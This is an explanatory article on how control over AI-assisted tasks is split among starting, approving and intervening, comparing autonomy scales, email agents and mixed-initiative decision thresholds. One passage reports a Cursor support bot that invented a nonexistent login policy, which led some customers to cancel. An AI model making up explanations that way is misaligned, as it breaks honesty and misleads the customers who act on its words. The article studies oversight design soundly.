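# Levels of human control over AI-assisted tasks: who starts, who approves and who can intervene

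## How can control over an AI-assisted task be divided?

Human control over an AI-assisted task is the set of powers a person keeps while a computer system does part of the work. The problem of dividing work between people and automatic equipment long predates current AI, and researchers who study pilots and plant operators have worked on it for decades. It now affects nearly everyone who writes on a phone. A spell checker can do far less than an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps towards a goal), but the designers of both had to decide whether the system may start by itself, whether a person must approve an action before it happens, and whether a person can still stop or undo it.

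### Tasks, operations and the three powers

A task is the whole job that a person wants done, such as arranging a trip. An operation is one step in the task that has its own effect, such as emailing a hotel or booking a room. The operator here is anyone who uses or supervises the AI system while it works, including someone who only watches. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which grades agents by the user's remaining role, uses "operator" more narrowly, for the most hands-on of five kinds of user.

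The difference between a task and an operation matters more with agents than with older tools, because an agent turns one request into many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that each step may carry little risk while the steps together do serious harm, but that a person who reviewed every step would lose the benefit of having an agent. So even when we know that a person requested a task, we know little about who controlled the operations within it.

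Initiation means starting an operation, which either the operator or the AI can do. Approval is a person's consent to the operation or its output, required before it takes effect. Intervention means stopping, changing, overriding or reversing an operation that has started or finished.

Asking an AI system for something is different from approving the result. Someone who tells a system to shorten a paragraph has started an operation, but can't have agreed to the shorter paragraph because they haven't seen it yet. Approval, as used here, comes after the system has settled on a particular result and the person has a chance to look at it. The difference arises when a request leaves room for interpretation, as requests to AI systems nearly always do.

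Intervention can also involve more than stopping the agent. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and described two ways users take back control. Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while takeover lets the user work directly in the browser or document where the agent was working. Neither determines whether the system aborts a half-finished operation at once or completes the current step first, and someone may then have to clean up what the agent has already done. Intervention is therefore a matter of degree, but for sorting tasks it is enough to ask whether the operator can stop or reverse the operation before most of its effect has set in.

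### Eight arrangements

The powers to start, approve and intervene in a task can vary independently. With two options for each, there are eight possible arrangements, all of which occur in everyday software. The table describes them from the ordinary user's point of view.

| Who starts the operation? | Must a person approve it? | Can the user stop or undo it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | Yes | An assistant moves a file to the trash on request, after the user confirms |
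| Person | Yes | No | An assistant sends an email on request, after the user confirms |
| Person | No | Yes | A writing tool rewrites a draft on instruction, with an undo button |
| Person | No | No | An assistant sends an email on request without showing it first |
| AI | Yes | Yes | A spell checker underlines a word and offers a correction |
| AI | Yes | No | A mail app suggests a reply, which the user sends |
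| AI | No | Yes | Autocorrect; a spam filter with a junk folder; navigation that reroutes; a bank's fraud hold |
| AI | No | No | A mail server rejects a message that the user never sees |

A spell checker underlines possible errors without being asked, but it changes a word only when the writer picks a correction, and the writer can undo the change with one keystroke. Autocorrect also acts unasked and can be undone, but it replaces the word without waiting for approval. A writer who doesn't notice may send a word they never typed, whereas a spell checker would have left the original typing error in place.

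The user controls a suggested email reply mostly before it is sent. According to Google's instructions, Gmail offers a response at the bottom of a message, and the user taps it, edits it if needed, and taps Send. After that, the user can stop the message only during the few seconds that Gmail can hold it back.

Gmail's spam filter moves suspicious messages to a separate folder on its own, and it sometimes moves the wrong ones. Stony Brook University's *Moving a Gmail Message Out of Trash or Spam* advises staff and students to check the folder and restore any messages that don't belong there. Gmail permanently deletes spam after 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, so a user who never opens the folder gets no benefit from being able to restore messages.

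The second treatment happens earlier, at the mail server. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail rejects some messages from senders who break its technical rules, and it increased both temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025. A rejected message does not reach any folder, so the recipient cannot intervene by restoring it. The sender usually receives an error notice and can fix the fault and try again.

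Navigation is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the operation. When an app finds a quicker road, it often switches the route without waiting for consent, and the driver can decline the change or ignore it until the app recalculates. The app changes only the route on the screen, and the driver still has to make every turn, whereas in a self-driving car the same software decision would move the vehicle.

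A bank's fraud software can block a card payment that it flags as suspicious. The AI starts the block without anyone's approval, and the block adds an approval step to the customer's payment. The customer can usually lift it by confirming the payment in a text message or phone call, but this can come too late if, for example, the payment was for a hotel's last room and another guest has since booked it.

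These powers can be divided between people. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for people who link the AI model Claude to their Google accounts, describes one example. On company plans, employees approve each email before Claude sends it by default, and they can let Claude send emails without asking only if the owner of the company's account allows it.

Four of the seven everyday tools are in the table row where the AI starts, nobody approves and the user can undo. This arrangement is common because it saves people from answering questions, and undoing lets them correct some of the errors. Other rows contain few tools. It seldom makes sense to ask people to confirm something they have just requested and can easily reverse, since the extra click protects against very little. Tools still ask for confirmation when the request was vague, or when the action affects other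 people before anyone reverses it. For example, Claude asks by default before it moves a Google Drive file to the trash, since colleagues may be using that file.

The two rows with neither approval nor undo are uncommon for a different reason. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a wrong one would do. The agent should take low-risk actions on its own, never take dangerous ones, and leave the rest to a person's judgment. By that reasoning, a system should perform an irreversible operation without approval only if a single mistake would do little damage. In practice, systems also skip approval when there are too many actions to ask about, as with a mail server handling messages, or no time to ask, as with an emergency brake. This reasoning concerns what careful designers would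 do, though, and doesn't measure what companies sell. Email assistants have recently begun to fill one of the empty rows.

### One email, four arrangements

Answering an email is a small job, and products now on the market divide it in very different ways.

In the most familiar arrangement, the person starts the task by asking the AI for a draft and approves the result by sending it. Mistakes in the draft do almost no harm before then. Gmail's Help Me Write, one of the features in Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, works this way. Since July 2026 the user can also revise the draft by typing an instruction such as "add the deadline", and can undo the change, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026).

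At the next level, the AI drafts before anyone asks. Gmail's phone apps have done this since 2017, when they gained Smart Reply, which offers three short answers to send or edit. Google's *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail* reported that the feature already produced 12 percent of mobile replies in Inbox, a separate mail app that Google has since closed. The drafts have grown longer and more personal. Kim (2026), in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, announced that Gmail's AI Inbox would prepare a reply whenever a message seems to need a quick one. The person still presses Send, but the software has chosen which message to answer and written the first draft, and a busy person may change neither.

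The third arrangement reverses the two roles, so the person asks for the reply and the AI sends it. Claude gained this ability in August 2026. By default, it shows the user the email and waits for approval, which gives the user about as much control as requesting a draft. In Auto mode, Claude can send the email without asking for approval, unless an automated check flags it as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, which reported the launch, noted that the user still has to ask for the reply. Some of the users it quoted were still uneasy, and one feared that Claude would reveal one client's confidential material to another.

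Google has so far kept the approval step for sending emails. Kim wrote that the company designed its Gemini Spark agent to ask before high-stakes actions, such as sending emails. Gangwar (2026) also reports, in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, that unreleased code in the Gmail app describes a feature that would let users hand over a whole inbox task to Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini would wait for confirmation before sending anything.

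Finally, an AI can answer messages without anyone on the sending side seeing its replies. Many companies run customer support this way. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices, and some wrote to customer support. A reply signed "Sam" blamed a new login policy. Fortune reported that the policy did not exist and that "Sam" was a support bot, which had made up the explanation. Some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Because customers had already read the emails and acted on them, the only intervention left was to acknowledge the error publicly, which a cofounder did.

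The Cursor case also shows that the question of who started a task can have more than one answer. A customer started the exchange by writing in, but was not operating the bot and did not know one was involved. The company had switched the bot on earlier, and no employee started, approved or stopped that particular reply.

A milder version of the same split occurs whenever someone gives an agent a job. The person starts the task, and the agent starts every operation within it. For example, if a user tells Claude to accept one of the dates a colleague has proposed, Claude decides which tools it needs. It may search the mailbox for the colleague's message, check the calendar for a free afternoon, and write and send the reply.

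Those operations can also be subject to different levels of control. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that, by default, tools that only read, such as those that retrieve emails, run without asking, while tools that write or delete need approval. Within one task, the user can therefore veto sending an email but has no say over the searching. Searching also carries some risk, because nobody can undo the reading of a private message. Coding agents have finer settings of the same kind. To know how much control they have over an agent, users need to check each kind of operation separately.

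### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on AI usually describe human control with three phrases from engineering, where a control system repeatedly observes, decides and acts in a loop. The three powers give these phrases fairly exact meanings. A human is in the loop if nothing takes effect until a person approves it. A human is on the loop if the AI acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop if the AI acts and no person can approve or intervene in time. These labels don't depend on who started the operation. Of the eight arrangements in the table, four put the human in the loop, two on it and two out of it.

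Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use the phrases in much the same way and explain when each suits an aircraft or spacecraft. Human approval suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. Human supervision suits work that moves too fast for a person to decide every step. Leaving the human out may be appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

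The difference between a person being "in" the loop and "on" the loop is what happens if they do nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval to a gate and intervention to a switch. If an agent needs consent to pay an invoice and the operator is at lunch, the invoice stays unpaid, but if the agent will pay in ten minutes unless the operator objects, the payment goes through. Being in the loop in this sense means only that the process cannot go forward without a human act. It does not guarantee careful control, because a compulsory sign-off remains a gate even if the person signs everything without reading it.

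A person's power to intervene depends on when they can act. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who can act before an output takes effect from one who reads the logs every week and can only change how the system behaves in future. They count both as on the loop, in different modes. By the stricter definition used here, the weekly reader is out of the loop for a payment that has already gone through and can't be recovered, but can still prevent the next one. Agents sometimes have a setting meant to keep the person close enough to act. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode", in which an agent that reaches a bank's website or an email account continues only under the user's direct supervision.

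A person can have different levels of control over different functions of the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. No driver could react fast enough to correct the braking, although the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The term "human-in-the-loop" would therefore accurately describe only the car's lane changes.

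Some writers use these terms more loosely, so it helps to check which power they mean. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the phrase to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention, which would include a spam filter. In debates about autonomous weapons, being in the loop has often meant that a human must initiate the attack. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) adds a further level, "human control", for systems that purely assist, and places suggested text in messaging apps one level down, under "human-in-the-loop". It counts fraud detectors as on the loop only if a human can override the decision afterwards. It counts robot vacuum cleaners as out of the loop, which seems too strict, since a person can intervene by picking one up and moving it.

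### What control costs and whom it protects

Workload is the time, attention and mental effort an operator needs to control a task. In the standard questionnaire for measuring it, NASA-TLX (the Task Load Index), people rate a job on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did.

Societal risk is the expected harm to people other than the operator, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results over everyone affected. It includes small harms that recur across many users. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 AI emails sent without the operator seeing them misleads its recipient and wastes an hour of their time. An operator who lets the system send 20 such emails a day would cause this mistake about once in 500 days, and might never hear of it. Ten million operators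 doing the same would waste 20,000 hours of other people's time every day.

People keep approval and intervention partly to reduce that risk, but both add to the operator's workload. Poretschkin and colleagues observe that systems which act without confirmation usually save their users time and effort. Too many approval prompts also weaken control, because a tired operator starts to click through them without reading. The choice is therefore how much of the operator's time and attention to spend on protecting other people, and on which operations.

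## Can the arrangements be ranked on one scale?

The eight arrangements may not fit on one scale because they combine three separate powers (initiation, approval and intervention). Carmakers, software companies and regulators often describe automation with a single level, such as the levels 0 to 5 for self-driving cars. A single level is easy to remember and compare. Researchers have proposed scales since the 1970s, and describing each one in terms of the three powers makes it easier to see what it leaves out.

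### Ten levels from undersea robots

The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and listed ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the list as guidance for designers.

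The original table filled three pages. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) gives a short version, which the table below paraphrases. The last column adds what the person can still do.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | Decide everything and hand the job over |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choose among them |
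| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Do it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Veto it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports what it did | Respond afterwards |
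| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Ask, then respond |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | Respond to whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Possibly nothing, for lack of any report |

Level 5 is the last level at which the system needs the person's approval to act, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. A search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014) shows how small this difference can look to the person. After each action, the robot beeped and gave its human teammate ten seconds to choose the next one, whether or not it could plan. If the teammate stayed silent, a robot that could plan went ahead with its own next step, while one that couldn't kept waiting.

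The length of the veto period also matters, but the scale doesn't record it. A widely used later version of the list replaces "plenty of time" at level 6 with "a restricted time to veto", so a veto period of ten seconds and one of a day would both count as level 6.

From level 8 onwards, the computer no longer automatically reports what it has done. A report doesn't itself give people the power to intervene, but they can rarely correct something they don't know about. At level 7 the computer always reports, but the value of the report depends on the operation. If an agent reports that it has moved a file to the trash, the user still has time to restore it, but a report that it has sent an email comes too late to stop the email. Both cases are at level 7 because the scale does not distinguish reversible operations from irreversible ones.

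The levels specify even less about who starts a task. Only level 10 clearly lets the computer decide to start one, and most of the others could describe a task started by either the human or the computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale therefore mainly measures approval and, at the higher levels, what the computer tells the human.

Researchers still use the ten levels to sort software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied them to tools that help people explore data through charts and found only five of the ten in use. At the highest level found, the system acts by itself and then informs the person.

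### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the idea of levels but gave a system a separate level for each of four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. These levels can differ widely, as in a navigation app. The scores below are an illustration, since apps differ.

| Function | What the app does | Level |
|---|---|---|
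| Gathering information | Collects traffic data without involving the driver | 10 |
| Analysing it | Estimates travel times, then displays them | 7 |
| Deciding | Switches to a quicker route unless the driver declines in time | 6 |
| Acting | Leaves all the driving to the driver | 1 |

The driver has complete control of the steering wheel but no say in the data collection, so it would be wrong to read the average of 6 as a veto over everything.

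Separate scores also show what changes when engineers replace one system with another. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives the example of a ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they fly too close to the ground but leaves the response to them. Its replacement, automatic collision avoidance, takes control if the pilot doesn't react, which puts it at level 7 for acting. The same paper describes a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual moments in a client's behaviour. The coach must interpret them and choose what to ask next, so the tool automates none of the deciding or acting.

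High automation at an early stage can weaken a person's control later on. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey about the fairness of automated judging, sets out separate levels for each stage of a judge's decision. At the low level of information gathering, the computer collects and displays material and offers ways to filter it. At the full level, the computer filters and ranks the material without displaying any of it. A judge could still sign every ruling in that arrangement, but would have little basis for refusing.

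Parasuraman and his co-authors also offered a way to choose the levels. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* explains that designers first check how a level would affect the operator's workload, alertness and skills, then consider how reliable the automation is and what consequences its errors would have.

It is less certain that levels predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that existing models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions often don't match real-life observations. Tsamados and colleagues add that designers lack proper guidance on applying the scale in different settings, and that even its creators now see it as less relevant. These criticisms weaken the case for using a level to forecast safety or performance more than the case for using it to describe who approves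 what.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

Agents plan their own work, which makes it harder to list their functions in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role.

To show that the roles don't depend on the technology, they keep everything else the same. The agent always has the same AI model, can browse the web, run code and write documents, and shares a computer with the user. The user also makes the same request each time, asking for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

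| Level and role | How the work proceeds | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers code completions. | The agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| L2, collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads the reports, and the user analyses the data. | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time |
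| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4, approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It asks for passwords and confirms the format of the final report. | The user approves consequential actions and can specify in advance which ones need approval |
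| L5, observer | The agent produces the whole report by itself. | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch |

The names don't match the three powers very closely. The "approver" at L4 approves far less than the "operator" at L1, whose agent does only what the user has requested or approved. An "observer" at L5 is on the loop if they watch the logs live and can reach the off switch in time, but out of the loop if they read the logs the next morning. Initiation follows the scale more closely, since the agent starts more operations at each step from L1 to L4.

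The essay mainly argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that capability alone doesn't determine it. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only do calculations has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Claude's email settings support this claim, since the same model can send emails with or without asking first.

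The test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose for measuring autonomy partly blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. If it doesn't, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. Suppose two agents have the same design and ask for help only when they are stuck. The one with the better AI model gets stuck less often, so it may score L5 while the other scores L4. Their scores would differ because of capability, even though the developers made the same choice about autonomy.

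Feng, McDonald and Zhang want to use the levels for "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests and then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, given the agent's model, tools and environment. If the developer added a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, it would need to renew the certificate.

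Certificates could help developers who combine agents from different companies. A group of only L1 agents would get nothing done, because each would wait for instructions, and a group of L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. But a certificate alone would be a poor guide to danger. The essay compares an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that can do so only after a user's simple approval, and concludes that their risks are similar.

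### A scale that runs in both directions

All these scales measure how much control a person gives up to a machine, but sometimes the machine supervises the person. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes tasks along eight dimensions, the "tensor" of its title. One dimension is the authority to decide, for which the paper lists 20 arrangements. In ten of them the AI decides and a person contributes, and in the other ten the roles are reversed.

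The two halves use the same roles, with the person and the AI swapped. Where the AI decides, a person may have to approve the decision ("human in the loop"), may be able to veto it ("human on the loop"), or may only be told about it ("human near the loop"). Where the person decides, the AI may have to approve the decision ("model in the loop") or may be able to veto it ("model on the loop"). A bank's fraud hold fits the second half, since the customer decides to pay and the software can veto the payment. The older scales don't cover this case because they list only what the computer may do and what the person may do about it.

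Some tools could fit in either half of Doshi and Moore's scale. A suggested email reply could be a single option that the AI offers to a human decision-maker, or a decision by the AI that needs human approval. The user sees the same text and the same Send button either way. The scale also begins only once there is something to decide, so it does not record who started the task.

### Two arrangements that no scale can order

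One arrangement clearly gives a person more control than another if it gives them all the same powers and at least one more. For example, a spell checker gives a writer more control than autocorrect because the writer can undo changes made by either, but the spell checker makes a change only if the writer approves it first.

This rule can rank 19 of the 28 pairs that the eight arrangements make. If one arrangement contains all the powers of another, the person has each of the three powers in both, in neither, or only in the larger one. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and removing the eight in which the two arrangements are identical leaves 19. In the other nine pairs, each arrangement gives the person a power that the other does not.

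A mail app might suggest a reply and send it only if the user approves. An assistant might instead send a reply when the user asks, without showing it first. In this example, nobody can recall either email. The app's user can check the words but depends on the software to suggest a reply, while the assistant's user decides when to reply but can't check the words. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts the app at level 5 and the assistant at level 7 if it reports back, but the scale can rank them only because it leaves out who started the operation.

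No single scale can rank the arrangements correctly for every task, because it must treat one power as more important and the right choice depends on the task. For an email to an important client, most people would probably rather check the words than control when the AI starts writing. For a fire alarm, the power to start matters more. If the alarm sounds only when software detects smoke and a guard confirms it, a guard who smells smoke before the software detects it cannot raise the alarm. A handle on the wall lets anyone start it without approval.

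### Can high automation and high control coexist?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the single scale for a different reason. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the ten levels, like the levels for self-driving cars, wrongly suggest that more automation must mean less human control. He instead plots automation on one axis and human control on the other, so that a product can score high on both. One of his examples is a phone camera, which adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, while the user frames the picture, decides when to take it and can edit it afterwards.

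He illustrates the chart with pumps that give pain medication to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little human control. A more automated pump chooses the dose based on body sensors and the time of day, but sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medicine, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. He prefers a design that keeps the trigger and adds software to calculate a suitable dose, while hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

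The preferred pump is more automated than the one with only a trigger, and the patient still decides when to ask for relief. Shneiderman is right that automation doesn't have to reduce every kind of control. But the patient does not approve the size of the dose and can't take it back once it is in the bloodstream. He rates the pump high on human control, but the patient's part of that control is mostly the power to initiate. His second axis has the same weakness as the ten levels, because it combines several powers into one score.

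The objection is also weaker for a single operation. An email either waits for approval or it doesn't, and removing the wait takes away a power the user had. High automation and high control can coexist mainly because a product performs many operations, and its designers can automate some and leave others to the user. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, comes close to this view when he divides driving into separate tasks. In his example, parking can be highly automated, the driver sets the speed and may use cruise control to hold it, and full human control is required when emergency vehicles are present.

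He also points out that control can depend on the timescale. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth choose where the rovers go in the longer term. A rover's level of autonomy is therefore different over the next minute than over the next month.

### Why people keep using ladders

A simple ladder has practical advantages over a chart or a list of powers. Few buyers will read a separate score for every operation of a mail assistant, and a regulator needs categories that an inspector can check. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote their four-level scheme, from "human control" to "out of the loop", partly for auditors, who can test whether a system ever completes a task without human confirmation. Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that researchers still needed to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two inspectors could place the same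 product at different points on his chart.

People who work with AI also think in steps. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the current default, and many expected to move towards human-on-the-loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The ladder gives such plans a shared vocabulary. In a defence surveillance project covered by the interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out human-on-the-loop use however good the technology becomes.

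These are good reasons to use a ladder for one operation at a time, or to state the highest level that any operation may reach, as an autonomy certificate would. Even then, two agents could both hold an L4 certificate although one user had asked to approve every email and the other only payments.

The same level number also means different things on different scales. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 5 means that the system acts after a human approves, while on Doshi and Moore's it means that a human can veto the action. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, it means that the user only observes, and on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, that the car drives itself everywhere.

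### Conflicting definitions of "human in the loop"

Replacing the numbers with words doesn't solve the problem, because published definitions of "human in the loop" contradict one another. Hobbs and Li use the phrase for systems that take no action without a person's approval. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. That paper argues many systems with the label are really "AI-in-the-loop", because a person keeps the final decision and the AI only assists.

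These two definitions give opposite results for the email tools from the previous section. Hobbs and Li would call Gmail's Help Me Write human-in-the-loop because nothing goes out until the user sends it, but under the 2026 paper's definition it would be AI-in-the-loop. Claude's Auto mode, which stops only for emails flagged as risky, fits the 2026 paper's description of human-in-the-loop but not Hobbs and Li's.

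Other definitions of "human in the loop" depend on different powers. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, links the phrase to situations where people need to take an active part in decisions. Someone could do that without approving each result. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports that, for weapons, the phrase refers to machines that select targets and use force only with a human command. That command could be an order given before the machine picks a target (initiation) or consent given afterwards (approval). A contract or law that requires a human in the loop is therefore hard to enforce unless it also lists the operations that must wait for a person's approval.

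## When should the AI start an operation without being asked?

Most of the scales leave out who starts an operation, but designers have to decide this for every feature. Software can wait for a command, offer to help, or act unasked. If it waits, users must notice that they need help and ask for it, so it can't warn them about a mistake they haven't spotted. An offer interrupts users but leaves the decision with them. Acting unasked saves the most effort when the software guesses correctly, but its wrong guesses usually do the most damage.

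### LookOut

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out how software could choose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or act. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start an operation. His example was LookOut, an add-on for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

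The estimate came from a text classifier, which Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut kept learning by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar. If an email didn't give a clear date, LookOut showed the most likely day, week or month instead of guessing a time. In one mode, an animated character asked the user aloud whether to make an appointment. If the user didn't answer, LookOut treated the silence as a no, and the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

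Even when LookOut acted without being asked, the user could edit the appointment and had to save it. Because the user still had to approve the result, a wrong guess usually did little more than open an unwanted window.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The user wants help | The user doesn't want help |
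|---|---|---|
| **The software acts** | The user saves several steps | A calendar covers what the user was reading |
| **The software does nothing** | The user opens the calendar by hand | The user carries on undisturbed |

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, given the evidence in the email, the two expected utilities are:

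Acting = p × (utility of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when unwanted)

Not acting = p × (utility of not acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility of not acting when unwanted)

The software should choose the option with the higher expected utility. Doing nothing is normally better when p is close to 0, and acting is better when p is close to 1. The two are equal at a threshold probability in between, which we can find by setting the equations equal to each other:

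Threshold = cost ÷ (cost + benefit)

The harm of starting an operation unasked is how much worse acting is than doing nothing if the user doesn't want help, and the benefit is how much better it is if they do.

Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0, while acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and −3 if not. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75 that the user wants help. If the software estimates that probability at 70 percent, it should do nothing, even though the user probably wants help.

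### Asking as a third option

The software can also ask. A question takes some of the user's time, so asking is usually worth less than acting when the user wants help. It also tends to do less harm when they don't. Suppose asking is worth 0.7 if wanted and −0.5 if not. The expected utilities are now:

Doing nothing = 0

Asking = 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.5

Acting = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Asking is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.42. Acting is better than asking if 4p − 3 is greater than 1.2p − 0.5, which is true when p is above 2.5 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.89. The software should therefore do nothing below 0.42, ask between 0.42 and 0.89, and act above 0.89.

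| Probability that the user wants help | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.14 | −1.80 | Do nothing |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.60 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Act |

At 0.80, acting is still better than doing nothing, but asking is better than both. The option to ask therefore reduces both the cases where the software acts without asking and the cases where it does nothing.

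A more harmful mistake raises the upper threshold. If an unwanted action is worth −10 instead of −3, the software should act only above 0.97, and at 0.95 it should ask. The lower threshold stays at 0.42 because it depends only on the values of asking and staying silent, which haven't changed. If an unwanted action is worth only −1, the upper threshold falls to about 0.63. If the penalty for an unwanted action is less than about 0.71, asking is never the best choice, because the question is too much trouble for the harm it prevents. This helps explain why autocorrect changes words without asking.

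The utilities also vary with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and less bad when the screen is big enough that the new window doesn't cover their work. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. He also measured how long people read an email before they scheduled anything. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

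### What the analysis leaves out

Someone has to set the utilities. LookOut came with default values that users could change, and it also let them set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is simpler, but it still implies a judgment about the utilities. A threshold of 0.9 between doing nothing and acting implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good, and few people could say whether they believe that about their calendar.

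The utilities also include only the user's gains and losses. Suppose an unwanted email causes a loss of 3 for its sender and another 7 for its recipient. Software that counts only the sender's loss will act when the probability that the user wants the email is above 0.89, but if it counted both losses, the threshold would be 0.97. An operation can also harm other people when the user does want it, as when someone asks an agent to send the same sales pitch to 5,000 strangers. Estimating the user's wishes more precisely would not protect those strangers.

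Finally, Horvitz analyses one decision at a time, but an agent makes many in a row. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that the user wants each of ten operations, and that its errors are independent. Each operation would pass the 0.89 threshold, but the chance that the user wants all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Deciding how often a person should check such a chain requires a separate calculation.

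### Experiments on unasked help

Experiments can help measure the value of unrequested help. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with a chatbot that waited for questions and for 20 minutes with an assistant that also offered suggestions. The share of test cases they passed was about 12 to 18 percent higher with the assistant, depending on its version. But only the assistant could see the students' code, so the improvement may have come from that access rather than from the unrequested suggestions.

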